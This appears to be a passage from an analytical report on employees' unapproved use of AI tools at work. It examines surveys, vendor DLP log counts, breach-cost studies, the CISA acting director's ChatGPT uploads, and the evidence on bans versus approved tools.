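When Microsoft asked British employees why they used unapproved tools, the most common answer, given by 41%, was that they were used to them from their private lives. Respondents also estimated that AI assistants saved them an average of 7.75 hours a week. Almost a full working day looks high, but people who believe that estimate will be reluctant to give up the tool. Among TELUS Digital's respondents, 60% said AI helped them finish tasks faster, but they were explaining why they liked AI in general, not why they broke a rule.

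Few people seem to weigh the time saved against the risk. Only 32% of Microsoft's respondents were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data they entered into consumer tools.

**No approved tool.** In Microsoft's survey, 28% said that their company did not offer an approved tool. Suppliers of such tools like to stress this reason, and it explains part of the problem, but it was less common than familiarity. In the TELUS Digital survey, 22% of employees with access to a company AI assistant still used personal accounts, according to HRD's *Employers warned of 'shadow AI' risks from employees*. In *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization*, Janke (2026) reports a finding that may help explain this: 72% of PagerDuty's respondents believed they understood how to use AI for their job better than the team in charge of it.

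**Unclear rules.** Only 29% of TELUS Digital's respondents said their organisation had clear AI guidelines, and 50% did not know whether they were complying with them. In the Melbourne survey, 56% of AI users had used a tool without knowing whether they were allowed to. These answers are believable because so many employers have written no policy, though some respondents may have had a fair idea of the rules and used ignorance as an excuse. An employer can easily check by asking staff to name the approved tools.

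Training does not clearly reduce misuse of AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 63% of employees with some AI training or education used AI in inappropriate or careless ways, compared with 46% of those without. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI, though it was fairly small in statistical terms. Much of this training probably taught people how to use AI but not what information to keep out of it. Trained employees were also more likely to check AI's output, so they were not simply careless.

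The evidence that managers' example leads junior staff to break AI rules is indirect. Employees with high incomes were the most likely to report inappropriate or careless use, at 70%, and were more likely than others to break AI policies. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that seniority may make people feel entitled to decide for themselves. High earners aren't always managers, and the survey doesn't show that junior staff copy them. Still, a junior employee who sees a director paste a contract into a personal AI account will probably learn more from that than from the policy. Some executives in Fortune's report privately thought the risk was overstated, and their staff may have noticed.

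People hide their AI use for fear of being judged, which has little to do with confidential data. Among workers who had used AI for their jobs, 33% told PagerDuty that they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers or leadership, and 29% would not hide it at all. The 61% in the Melbourne survey who had avoided revealing their AI use must therefore include many people who broke no rule.

Xia and colleagues interviewed 19 knowledge workers in depth and found another motive for hiding AI use. Some saw removing the traces of AI from a text as proof of their expertise, since it takes skill to know what to change. The researchers had excluded people whose employers explicitly banned generative AI, so at least some of this hiding happened without an explicit ban. The sample is too small to show how common the attitude is. But an employee who is proud that nobody can tell a chatbot wrote a report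 will hesitate to tell the security team that they gave the chatbot a client's figures, even if the employer promises not to punish honest mistakes.

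## What network logs and breach records show

Several companies that sell monitoring software publish yearly totals from their customers' logs, and these totals leave little doubt that people put confidential data into AI tools every day. There is much less evidence that this has harmed anyone.

### How the software counts an incident

An employer can monitor AI use in several places. A filter on the company network inspects traffic between employees' browsers and outside websites. A browser extension can record what people type, paste or upload, and often which account they are logged in to. A program installed on the computer can also track files into applications outside the browser.

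When an engineer pastes code into ChatGPT at a company that uses a network filter, the filter recognises the site as an AI tool, identifies the account if it can, and checks the text for anything the employer has marked as sensitive. If company policy forbids sending that kind of data to that tool, the filter logs a violation and may also warn the engineer or block the paste. Netskope, which sells these filters, counts attempts to send forbidden data, so a logged violation does not prove that anything left the company.

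Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) lists the usual ways of recognising sensitive text:

- exact matching, which looks for known items such as customer numbers;
- fingerprints, short codes calculated from a protected document so that the software can recognise copies of it;
- regular expressions, which describe patterns such as the 16 digits of a payment card;
- dictionaries of telling words, such as the name of a secret project.

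These methods work best on whole files and fixed formats. People using a chatbot tend to send fragments and screenshots, which may look harmless one at a time. A chemist who asks ten questions, each about one ingredient, could reveal a formula without triggering any of the four tests. The software also flags material that isn't confidential, such as sample code an engineer copied from a public manual.

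Some disclosures leave no record on any system the employer monitors, such as when an employee photographs a screen with a personal phone and uploads the picture over the mobile network. Others are visible only to some monitoring software. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report Six-Month Update* (2026) notes that desktop AI applications can read local files directly, which a tool that watches only the browser would miss. Browser extensions with AI features can collect the pages a person views even if the person pastes nothing, and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found unauthorised ones in the browsers of more than 15% of users at the average company.

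### Netskope's 223 violations a month

The most widely quoted count comes from Netskope, which analysed its customers' traffic from October 2024 to October 2025. The average organisation recorded 223 violations a month involving generative AI, committed by 3% of the people who used such tools. The quarter of organisations with the most violations averaged 2,100 a month, committed by 13% of users. Source code accounted for 42% of violations, regulated data such as health and financial records for 32%, and intellectual property such as contracts and research for 16%.

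Applied to a firm with 1,000 AI users, these averages give:

| | Average organisation | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| People with at least one violation a month | 30 | 130 |
| Violations a month | 223 | 2,100 |
| Violations per person | About 7 | About 16 |

The last row depends on the choice of 1,000 users. In a firm with 5,000 AI users and the same 223 violations, 150 people would commit about 1.5 each. Seven is also an average, and the real distribution is probably very uneven. Companies that supply data to Verizon have reported for years that a small group of people commits many of the policy violations. One developer who pastes code all day could account for half of the 223.

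Some of the other 97% may also have broken the rules. According to Netskope, half of organisations have no enforceable data protection policy for generative AI, so their software has no rules to check prompts against. The 3% figure also covers a single month, whereas the 48% of AI users in the Melbourne survey who had uploaded company information could have done so at any time.

Netskope published newer figures for June 2025 to July 2026. The average organisation had 69 violations a week, or about 300 a month, up from 44 a week a year earlier. The monthly figure can't be read as a rise from the earlier report's 223, because the two reports measure different populations. The first found that 15% of people used AI apps in a month, while the second starts from 34% in a week and covers only a subset of customers.

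The newer report separates these "upstream" violations from "downstream" ones, in which an AI tool gives someone data they aren't allowed to see. For example, an assistant connected to the personnel folder might show a junior employee the director's salary. Downstream violations rose from 12 to 31 a week as companies connected AI tools to more of their own data. Adding them to the upstream count would mix two problems, because data exposed downstream may never have left the company.

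### Sensitive data and forbidden data

Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) gives a much more alarming figure, finding that 39.7% of employees' interactions with AI tools involved sensitive data. The company, which sells software that tracks how data moves, studied hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies. The figure is a share of interactions, so a prompt that mentions one customer counts the same as a pasted database, but people often repeat it as a share of data.

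Each customer sets its own rules for what counts as "sensitive." Cyberhaven excluded customers that label everything sensitive, but its sample could still have included a company that labels nearly everything sensitive.

The trend is unclear. BetaNews' *AI tools present critical data risks in the enterprise* gives a figure of 34.8% from an earlier Cyberhaven study, as a share of corporate data put into AI tools. The website Shadow AI Watch reports that the figure was 10.7% two years before the 39.7%. It describes the sample as seven million workers, which does not match Cyberhaven's own description, so the 10.7% deserves caution. Even if all three figures are correct, some of the rise could come from customers labelling more of their data.

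Cyberhaven estimates that the average employee enters sensitive data into an AI tool once every three days. At that rate, 1,000 people would do so about 7,000 times in a month of 21 working days, roughly 30 times Netskope's 223 violations. Differences in customers and detection probably explain part of the gap, but much of it may come from what the two companies count. For example, a salesperson who puts a customer list into an enterprise account approved for that purpose has entered sensitive data without breaking a rule.

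The same difference affects which kinds of data top each list. Code makes up 42% of Netskope's violations but only 8.3% of everything Cyberhaven's customers put into AI tools, behind sales material at 14.5% and research at 10.7%. Code is also fairly easy for software to recognise, so it may be overrepresented among detected violations.

### How many people use personal accounts

An employee's choice of account often decides whether entering a piece of data breaks the rule, and four publishers have measured it in different ways:

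| Publisher | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | AI users with non-corporate accounts on work devices | 67% |
| Akamai | AI conversations at work under a personal identity | 47% |
| Netskope | AI users who use personal apps, alone or alongside managed ones | 44% |
| Cyberhaven | ChatGPT use through personal accounts | 32% |

The share of users and the share of conversations can differ, since someone with two accounts may do nearly all their work in one. But the publishers disagree even about ChatGPT alone. Akamai, using data from LayerX, a browser security company it recently bought, puts the share of conversations on personal accounts above 60%, almost twice Cyberhaven's figure. Neither company drew a random sample of employers, so an employer can't assume that either figure applies to its own staff.

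Akamai also found that 14.4% of conversations under a corporate email address took place on a personal subscription. Employers can easily overlook these accounts because the address makes them look approved, but the employer has no contract covering them. Akamai states that the provider used this data for training, but consumer terms only permit the provider to do so and don't establish that it did.

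Employees moved towards managed accounts for a while. In Netskope's first dataset, the share of AI users with personal apps fell from 78% to 47% in a year. In the newer dataset, the share stopped falling around March 2026 and then rose slightly.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) lists its 67% figure under unauthorised services, although some employers may allow personal accounts.

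### Why a rising count does not mean more disobedience

The number of violations in a log depends on three quantities:

violations logged = entries into AI tools × share that the rules forbid × share of forbidden entries that the software detects

Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 entries a month, 5% of them break the rules, and the software detects 40% of those. The log shows 200 violations. The next month it shows 400. Any of these changes could be responsible:

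| What changed (illustrative) | Entries | Forbidden | Detected | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 5% | 40% | 200 |
| Staff used AI twice as much | 20,000 | 5% | 40% | 400 |
| The employer forbade more kinds of data | 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 400 |
| The employer bought better software | 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 400 |
| Staff became more careless | 10,000 | 10% | 40% | 400 |

Only the last row of the table describes worse behaviour. In the third row, staff typed exactly what they had typed the month before. A company with no rules would log zero violations and so appear to be the most compliant employer in the table.

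Cyberhaven recorded 80% more movements of data into and out of online AI tools in June 2026 than a year earlier, although the share of employees using the tools barely changed during the first five months of 2026. If the share of movements involving sensitive data stayed the same, the number of such movements would also have risen by 80%.

Netskope's own data suggest that violations per prompt are falling. In the first report, prompts in the average organisation rose from 3,000 to 18,000 a month while violations only doubled, so the rate fell from about 37 violations per 1,000 prompts to about 12. In the newer report, it fell from about 29 to 15. These rates are rough, because an organisation with a typical number of prompts may not have a typical number of violations.

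Netskope takes the slower growth in violations as a sign that many go undetected. It may be right, since many organisations lack enforceable policies. But staff may have become more careful, or moved to approved accounts where the same text breaks no rule. AI agents may also explain the newer figures. Netskope attributes most of the growth in prompts to them, and an agent can send hundreds of harmless prompts while fixing one program. The logs alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

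### From a logged event to a breach

Verizon distinguishes an incident, which compromises the security of information, from a breach, in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data. Its report covers more than 22,000 breaches up to October 2025, using data from almost a hundred contributors, including law enforcement, insurers and investigators.

The report's figures on shadow AI come from a different source, the logs of data loss prevention (DLP) software. In these logs, use of unapproved AI tools was the third most common type of non-malicious insider action, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. Over roughly the same period, the share of employees who used AI at least once every 15 days tripled from 15% to 45%, so wider AI use could account for much of the growth.

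Verizon examined 858,440 logged events in which data went to generative AI tools. Source code was the most common type of data by a large margin, followed by images and structured data such as tables. Research and technical documents made up 3.2%, or about 27,000 events. These may be the most serious events for an employer worried about trade secrets, though some technical documents, such as published manuals, are not secret.

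None of these events is automatically a confirmed breach. Verizon discusses shadow AI in its chapter on privilege misuse, a category with 766 confirmed breaches, just under 4% of the total. Those breaches cover every kind of deliberate misuse by insiders, including staff taking files to a new employer, so we can't tell from the total how many involved a chatbot. Dividing 766 by the number of logged events would also be meaningless, because the two datasets come from different companies.

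Verizon classes it as a breach when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. By the same reasoning, pasting a client's contract into a consumer chatbot would be a breach as soon as the provider received it. An employer worried about competitors would want to know whether anyone else ever saw the contract, but neither the classification nor the network log shows this.

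### What IBM found about harm

The figures most often quoted on harm come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). For the report, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. One in five organisations reported a breach due to security incidents involving shadow AI. Where shadow AI was common, breaches cost about $670,000 more on average than where there was little or none.

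Every organisation in the study had already been breached, so the one-in-five figure applies only to breached organisations. IBM also defines shadow AI broadly, as any use of AI without the employer's approval or oversight. This includes pasting a document into an unapproved AI tool, but also using an unapproved AI system that a department built for itself. Hackers can break into such a system even if no employee has pasted a secret anywhere.

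The sample also leaves out much of what the data rule is meant to prevent. Each breach that Ponemon studied exposed between 2,960 and 113,620 records, and a record typically holds data about one customer or employee. A chemist who pastes a formula into a chatbot exposes no such records, so even a disastrous leak would probably not have been included in the sample.

Breaches involving shadow AI exposed intellectual property in 40% of cases, compared with 33% of all breaches. Personal data about customers or staff was still exposed more often than intellectual property.

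Shadow AI may not have caused the extra $670,000. An organisation that doesn't know which AI tools its staff use may also be slow to install security updates and notice intruders, and either would make a breach more expensive. The amount of shadow AI is also uncertain, because interviewees were describing AI use that their organisation had by definition not approved or overseen.

IBM's 2026 *Cost of a Data Breach Report* covered 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The share of incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43%, according to *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. Nearly half of these incidents involved lost or compromised data, and more than one organisation in five reported paying a regulatory fine.

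The doubling may partly reflect a change in what was measured. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, whereas the 2025 figure was a share of organisations. Greater awareness could also have raised the figure, because investigators in 2026 are more likely to ask about AI tools than they were in 2024.

Baker Donelson reports that the average cost of shadow AI incidents rose 16%, from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. The average for all breaches rose 12%, to $4.99 million (IBM, 2026), so most of the increase seems to reflect breaches becoming more expensive in general.

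There is a large gap between these studies and the network logs. The average organisation in Netskope's first report would log almost 2,700 violations a year. If even 1% of them led to visible harm, it would have about 27 damaging cases a year, and public examples would probably be easier to find. This suggests that most violations cause no harm that the employer notices, although the loss of a trade secret can stay hidden. In Akamai's main example of an accidental disclosure, a US official put internal documents from the cybersecurity agency CISA into a public AI system, and the only consequence Akamai describes is a review of how federal agencies use such systems.

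### Who publishes the data

Netskope, Cyberhaven and Akamai sell software for controlling what employees send to AI tools, and their reports recommend such software. IBM and Verizon also sell security services. All five therefore have a reason to emphasise risk, but their access to customers' systems also gives them data that nobody else can collect. The companies that buy monitoring software are not typical either, since they may have more secrets to protect than other employers or may already have had a leak.

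Some of these sources are more independent than others. Ponemon collected IBM's data independently, but IBM paid for the research, analysed the results and wrote the report. Verizon's breach collection is probably the best check on any single vendor because it combines data from many contributors, but its figures on shadow AI still depend on DLP suppliers. The Melbourne survey is independent of these vendors but contains no logs. No university, regulator or statistical office seems to publish a comparable count from network logs, or to have tracked what happened to a sample of pasted documents.

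An employer can get better evidence from its own systems. It can keep the rules and software fixed for a few months and count violations per 1,000 entries, separately for agents and people. It can also test what the software misses by having staff paste in 100 dummy documents that resemble real secrets. If the software flags 40 of them, the true number of violations is perhaps two and a half times the number in the log, plus any that employees commit on their own phones.

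## Bans, blocking and approved tools: what changes behaviour

The US official in Akamai's example was Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American government networks against hackers. CISA blocked ChatGPT by default but had made an exception for him.

### The exception at CISA

Gottumukkala joined CISA in May 2025 and soon asked its chief information officer's office for permission to use ChatGPT. CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), was blocking it for other employees at the time. That summer he uploaded contracting documents to the public version, according to Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026), which relied on four anonymous DHS officials. None of the documents was classified, but some were marked "for official use only", meaning they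 were sensitive and not for public release.

Security software at CISA flagged the uploads, and one official said there were several alerts in the first week of August alone. Senior DHS officials then reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm, but their conclusion is not public.

CISA's spokesperson replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that his use was short-term and limited. The agency said he last used it in mid-July, as Hansen also reported in *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*. That is at least two weeks before the August alerts, but both dates could be right if the software or its operators were slow to flag the uploads. In its published replies, the agency disputed the timing but did not deny that he had uploaded the documents.

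On 5 February 2026 Senator Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala to provide, by 19 February, a list of the uploaded documents, the findings of the review, and whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. No answer seems to be public. A week after that deadline, DHS moved him to a post at its headquarters, which a senior official confirmed to Axios (*CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive lists the uploads among several controversies of his tenure, and a DHS official praised his work when confirming the move, so it would be wrong to conclude that he lost the job because of the uploads.

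If the officials' account is right, CISA was better at detecting the uploads than at preventing them. The marking probably helped with detection, since DLP software can easily search for a fixed phrase, but an alert after an upload comes too late to stop the document from leaving. The exception seems to have removed the block on the website without adding one for marked documents, so in practice anyone allowed to use the tool could put anything into it.

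The exception also had an awkward approval process, because the staff who had to decide worked for the man who was asking. One of Politico's sources claimed that he had forced their hand. That is one anonymous person's view, but few offices would find it easy to refuse the head of their own agency. A clause on exceptions might run:

An exception names one person, one tool, the kinds of data allowed and an end date. Someone outside the applicant's reporting line approves it. Software still blocks marked documents while the exception is in force, and the security team reviews the log when it ends.

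### What people do under a ban

The best evidence on employer policy and AI use comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of jobs and pay. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024), which covers 18,000 workers, found that employers' restrictions were among the main barriers to using ChatGPT. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) cites the survey as evidence that restrictions from superiors are the primary reason for low use.

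A second survey round in late 2024 brought the total to 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard report that 83% of workers used chatbots when their employer encouraged it and 47% when it did not. Employers' attitudes therefore seem to matter a great deal, but this compares encouragement with its absence, not permission with a ban. Employers may also be more likely to encourage AI where staff are already keen on it. And the surveys recorded whether people used chatbots, not what they typed, so someone who asked for a recipe and someone who pasted in a client's accounts could both count as users.

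Cha, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, interviewed 39 blind and low-vision software professionals in 2024 and early 2025. Eight worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and five of those eight admitted using it secretly. Three participants said they used it on a personal laptop instead of company devices. Another, who sometimes has colleagues reporting to them, had ignored secret use by others as long as they seemed responsible and their work improved.

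Eight people are too few to give a rate, and even if they had been a random sample, a result of five out of eight would mean the true share could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine in ten. These professionals also have an unusually strong reason to break a ban, because AI tools can describe diagrams and search logs that a screen reader handles badly. Without the tools, many would have to ask sighted colleagues for help repeatedly. One explained that finding a chat message with keyboard commands takes too long while a meeting waits. Cha and colleagues recommend that employers consider AI as an accommodation for disabled staff. This would be a better basis for an exception than seniority.

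The interviews support one part of the argument against bans, since some people moved their AI use to machines their employer could not monitor. It is less clear how much confidential data they entered into AI tools there, because a programmer, for example, can ask a chatbot on a personal laptop how a public software library works without disclosing anything confidential.

### What Australian infrastructure operators report

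*From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 32 senior people at 27 organisations that run water, energy and communications services. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, conducted the interviews between December 2025 and April 2026. At 26 of the 27 organisations, interviewees described shadow AI as common. Some estimated that 80 or 90% of staff used it.

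The one organisation that reported no shadow AI had blocked all unapproved AI tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. This is the study's most encouraging case for blocking, but it relies on what a manager could see. An interviewee elsewhere pointed out that staff could still photograph a screen with a phone. The other operators that blocked tools still reported shadow AI, though some of it may have begun before the block. Early blocking may work better because people have not yet built their routines around a chatbot, but one organisation out of 27 is not much evidence for that.

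Most of the operators preferred to monitor AI use and talk to staff. Their software detected engineering drawings, spreadsheets and draft submissions to regulators going into public tools, and one organisation logged more than 1,300 DLP events in a month. Managers often responded with a conversation or more training. Several called the incidents minor, usually because they had involved no customer data. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues object that a water company's internal documents may matter to national security even if they name no customers. They also warn that each harmless incident makes the next seem more normal, so an organisation can come to accept a risk without deciding to.

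That is a fair criticism of using monitoring instead of blocking. The interviewees were also describing their own organisations' controls, which gives them some incentive to sound confident. None had measured staff behaviour with and without a block.

### When the employer supplies a tool

Operators often responded by supplying an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. Some blocked public chatbots only after the approved one was ready. This order makes sense, because staff who have to wait months for a replacement have time to find a workaround.

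According to the interviewees, approved tools reduced the use of unapproved ones but did not end it. At one operator, people had been using ChatGPT before any policy existed, and they carried on out of habit. Others found the approved tool less capable or harder to get. The surveys and logs show a similar pattern. Some of TELUS Digital's respondents who had a company assistant still used personal accounts, and in Netskope's data the share of AI users with personal apps fell sharply before levelling off.

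Netskope's figures are the closest evidence here to a before-and-after comparison, and they are consistent with people switching from personal accounts to managed ones when employers provide them. But the figures combine many employers, some of which may have blocked personal accounts in the same year. A better study would follow the same staff before and after their employer supplied a tool, and compare them with staff still waiting for it.

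An approved tool also has to be usable by everyone it is offered to. One participant in Cha and colleagues' study couldn't use their company's own version of ChatGPT because it was inaccessible to blind people.

Approved tools can also create new risks. Several Australian interviewees complained that suppliers had switched on AI features in already approved software, sometimes with little notice. Staff then tried the features before the security team had assessed them. Approved assistants can also cause the "downstream" exposure that Netskope counted, even when they show an employee data that the employee technically had access to but would never have found.

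Privacy law can also complicate the choice. Yang and colleagues describe a January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg Labour Court on an employer that let staff use ChatGPT through personal accounts. The court held that the employer was not monitoring its employees, because it did not know who used ChatGPT, when or how much. An employer that supplies managed accounts gets this information, which helps security but may create duties towards its staff.

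### Training, warnings and openness

Many of the Australian operators required training on generative AI and data sensitivity, and interviewees often considered it more effective than technical restrictions, but the training rarely dealt with shadow AI directly. In the Melbourne survey, trained employees reported more careless use, though this doesn't show what effect the training had.

A randomised trial would avoid that problem. A large one has tested training on a related subject, phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months (*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, 2025). The failure rates of trained and untrained staff differed by less than two percentage points on average. Training about AI might do better,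 because a person who pastes a contract into a chatbot has not been tricked and may not know the rule. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that an annual course alone will change much.

An on-screen warning reaches people just as they are about to paste. One Australian operator showed a message telling staff not to share sensitive data, and another used software that nudged staff towards the approved tool. Netskope reported in 2024 that more than half of the users who saw one of its warnings changed what they were doing. That is promising, but Netskope sells the warnings, and the figure has no comparison group. Some of those users may have removed a client's name and pasted the rest, which could be an improvement or just a way past the filter. Others may have used an AI tool on their phones instead.

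Employers can also ask people to disclose when they use AI. Yang and colleagues tested disclosure in an experiment at a consulting firm that prohibited staff from putting client information into prompts. Two junior analysts wrote four research briefs without AI and then revised them with ChatGPT. During a training session, the researchers randomly assigned managers to one of two rooms to evaluate the briefs. Only the managers in one room learned which briefs had involved ChatGPT.

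Disclosure gave managers better information, but they undervalued the analysts' contribution when they knew they had used ChatGPT, which gives analysts a good reason not to disclose it. The experiment did not measure leaks, and the analysts were master's students hired for the study. Still, it suggests that asking staff to disclose AI use may fail if managers value AI-assisted work less, even when they promise not to punish anyone.

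### Finding agents that nobody approved

Blocking a chatbot's website does little to stop an AI agent that runs on an employee's computer and reaches a model by another route. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues' interviewees reported no unapproved agents, but Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 software developers' environments, in which about half of the developers had installed at least one connector that gives an agent access to tools or data. Developers are not typical of staff at a water company, so these findings could both be true. The Australian managers may also have had agents they could not see.

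In November 2026 Canale and Soulis published Agent Detector, a free program that looks for such agents on Windows computers. Agents are hard to identify by behaviour alone because ordinary software may also connect to an outside server and run commands. The researchers call an ordinary program that does this a "behavioural twin" of the agent. Agent Detector therefore also checks which service a program connects to, how it is configured and what else is on the machine.

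The researchers tested Agent Detector on one computer with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, and repeated the test five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone wrongly flagged every twin. Agent Detector flagged none of them and found every agent in most of the runs. The researchers, who built both the program and the test, acknowledge that the test is too small to rank detectors.

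Agents that run only now and then were much harder to find. A single scan caught one about a third of the time. The program scans every hour, and if the scans were independent, it would have a 96% chance of catching such an agent at least once in eight scans. But they may not be independent, because an agent that starts just after each scan and finishes before the next could be missed every time.

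Agent Detector shows the user a notice and records that the user has acknowledged it, but does not block anything. The evaluation showed that the program can find many agents under controlled conditions, but the researchers did not test whether people stop using an unapproved agent after acknowledging the notice.

### The argument over bans

The UK's NCSC is probably the most authoritative critic of relying on bans. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the NCSC's September 2026 post advised employers to build a culture in which staff can talk openly about the tools they want, and to set clear limits on safe use. Employees adopt unapproved tools when security policies do not meet business needs, according to quotations in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* summarises the advice as saying that simple bans are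 unlikely to be effective, while ITPro presents the same post as a call for a crackdown. In the quoted passages, the NCSC advises employers to find out why people use these tools, offer secure alternatives, and reduce the risk without expecting to eliminate it, which is milder than either account.

The NCSC had given similar advice about unapproved software before AI tools became a main concern. Its *Shadow IT* guidance explains that staff usually turn to unofficial tools because they are struggling to do a task with the official ones. *Spotlight on shadow IT*, an NCSC blog post by Simon B (2023), adds that technical controls are only part of the solution. This advice is sensible and based on long experience. But the research the NCSC cited in 2026, Microsoft's survey of UK employees, shows only how common unapproved AI tools are, not whether those employees would have disclosed more or less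 under a ban.

DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026) predicts that the organisations with the fewest incidents will be those that offer simple, approved tools, rather than those with the strictest bans. This is a forecast from a company that sells security services. Canale and Soulis quote another study, in which a mathematical model put the risk remaining under a ban close to the risk under basic controls. Such a result depends on how many people the model's makers assume will obey, and a ban will look useless if they assume that most people will evade it.

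The case for bans is based on data that should never leave the organisation, such as the design of a weapon or the name of a protected witness. An enterprise contract is not enough protection for such data, because the provider still receives a copy that a thief could steal or a court could demand. No experiment can settle how much of this risk is acceptable. But the argument supports banning certain data from outside tools, or providing a tool that runs entirely on the employer's own machines, more than it supports banning every outside tool. DHS has an in-house tool of this kind, DHSChat, which keeps what staff enter on federal networks.

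A second argument is that blocking stops casual leaks. Most people who paste confidential text are trying to save a few minutes, and many will give up if the website does not open, because moving a long contract from a locked-down laptop to a phone takes effort. The Danish surveys support the general point that restrictions reduce AI use, and in the Melbourne survey some employees avoided AI because their employer had not allowed it.

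Critics of bans reply that the remaining use moves out of sight. Both sides may be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that staff at one company put confidential text into AI tools 400 times a month, and that the company could choose between three policies:

| Policy (illustrative) | Entries into personal accounts | Entries into approved accounts | What the employer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
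| Monitoring only | 400 | 0 | Many of the entries |
| Blocking | 100, all on personal phones | 0 | None of them |
| Approved tool | 50 | 750 | Nearly all of them |

In this example, blocking reduces disclosures by three-quarters, but the employer cannot see any of those that remain. The result depends mainly on how many entries move to phones. If 350 moved instead of 100, the employer would lose nearly all its information in return for a small reduction in disclosures. The interviews show that some people do switch to phones, but not how many.

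The last row illustrates a third argument for bans, that approved tools increase the total amount of data going to outside companies. Here the total doubles to 800 entries because staff feel free to use AI. The near doubling of use among encouraged workers in Denmark makes this plausible, although those surveys did not count confidential entries. Compared with blocking, the approved tool leads to 50 fewer entries in personal accounts but 750 more in approved ones, so it reduces the total risk only if an approved entry is less than one-fifteenth as dangerous as a personal one.

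That may well be true if the employer mainly fears that the provider will train on its data, since an enterprise contract normally rules that out. It is unlikely to be true if the employer mainly fears a break-in at the provider, because hackers could steal text from either kind of account. An employer worried about break-ins would do better with a tool that runs on its own machines, or with a provider that deletes each request immediately. Employers also have to weigh the value of the work, which the table leaves out. A company might reasonably accept somewhat more risk for a tool that saves its staff several hours a week.

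A large employer could test much of this by introducing blocks and approved tools in different departments in random order. It would need to ask staff anonymously about using AI tools on personal phones as well as check network logs, because the logs would miss that use and make the blocked departments look best.

The two sides disagree least about bans on a single product. In October 2026 DHS ordered civilian federal agencies to remove the Chinese developer DeepSeek's AI immediately. According to *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026), the order cited data going to servers in China, possible malware and the risk to federal computer systems. All 27 Australian operators had also blocked DeepSeek on their government's advice, though most preferred not to block AI tools in general. Such a ban inconveniences staff little as long as they have another chatbot that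 does the same work, so they have less reason to evade it. It also leaves room for argument about some safe uses, because the concern about servers in China applies to DeepSeek's own service but not to a copy of its published weights on an agency's own isolated machines.
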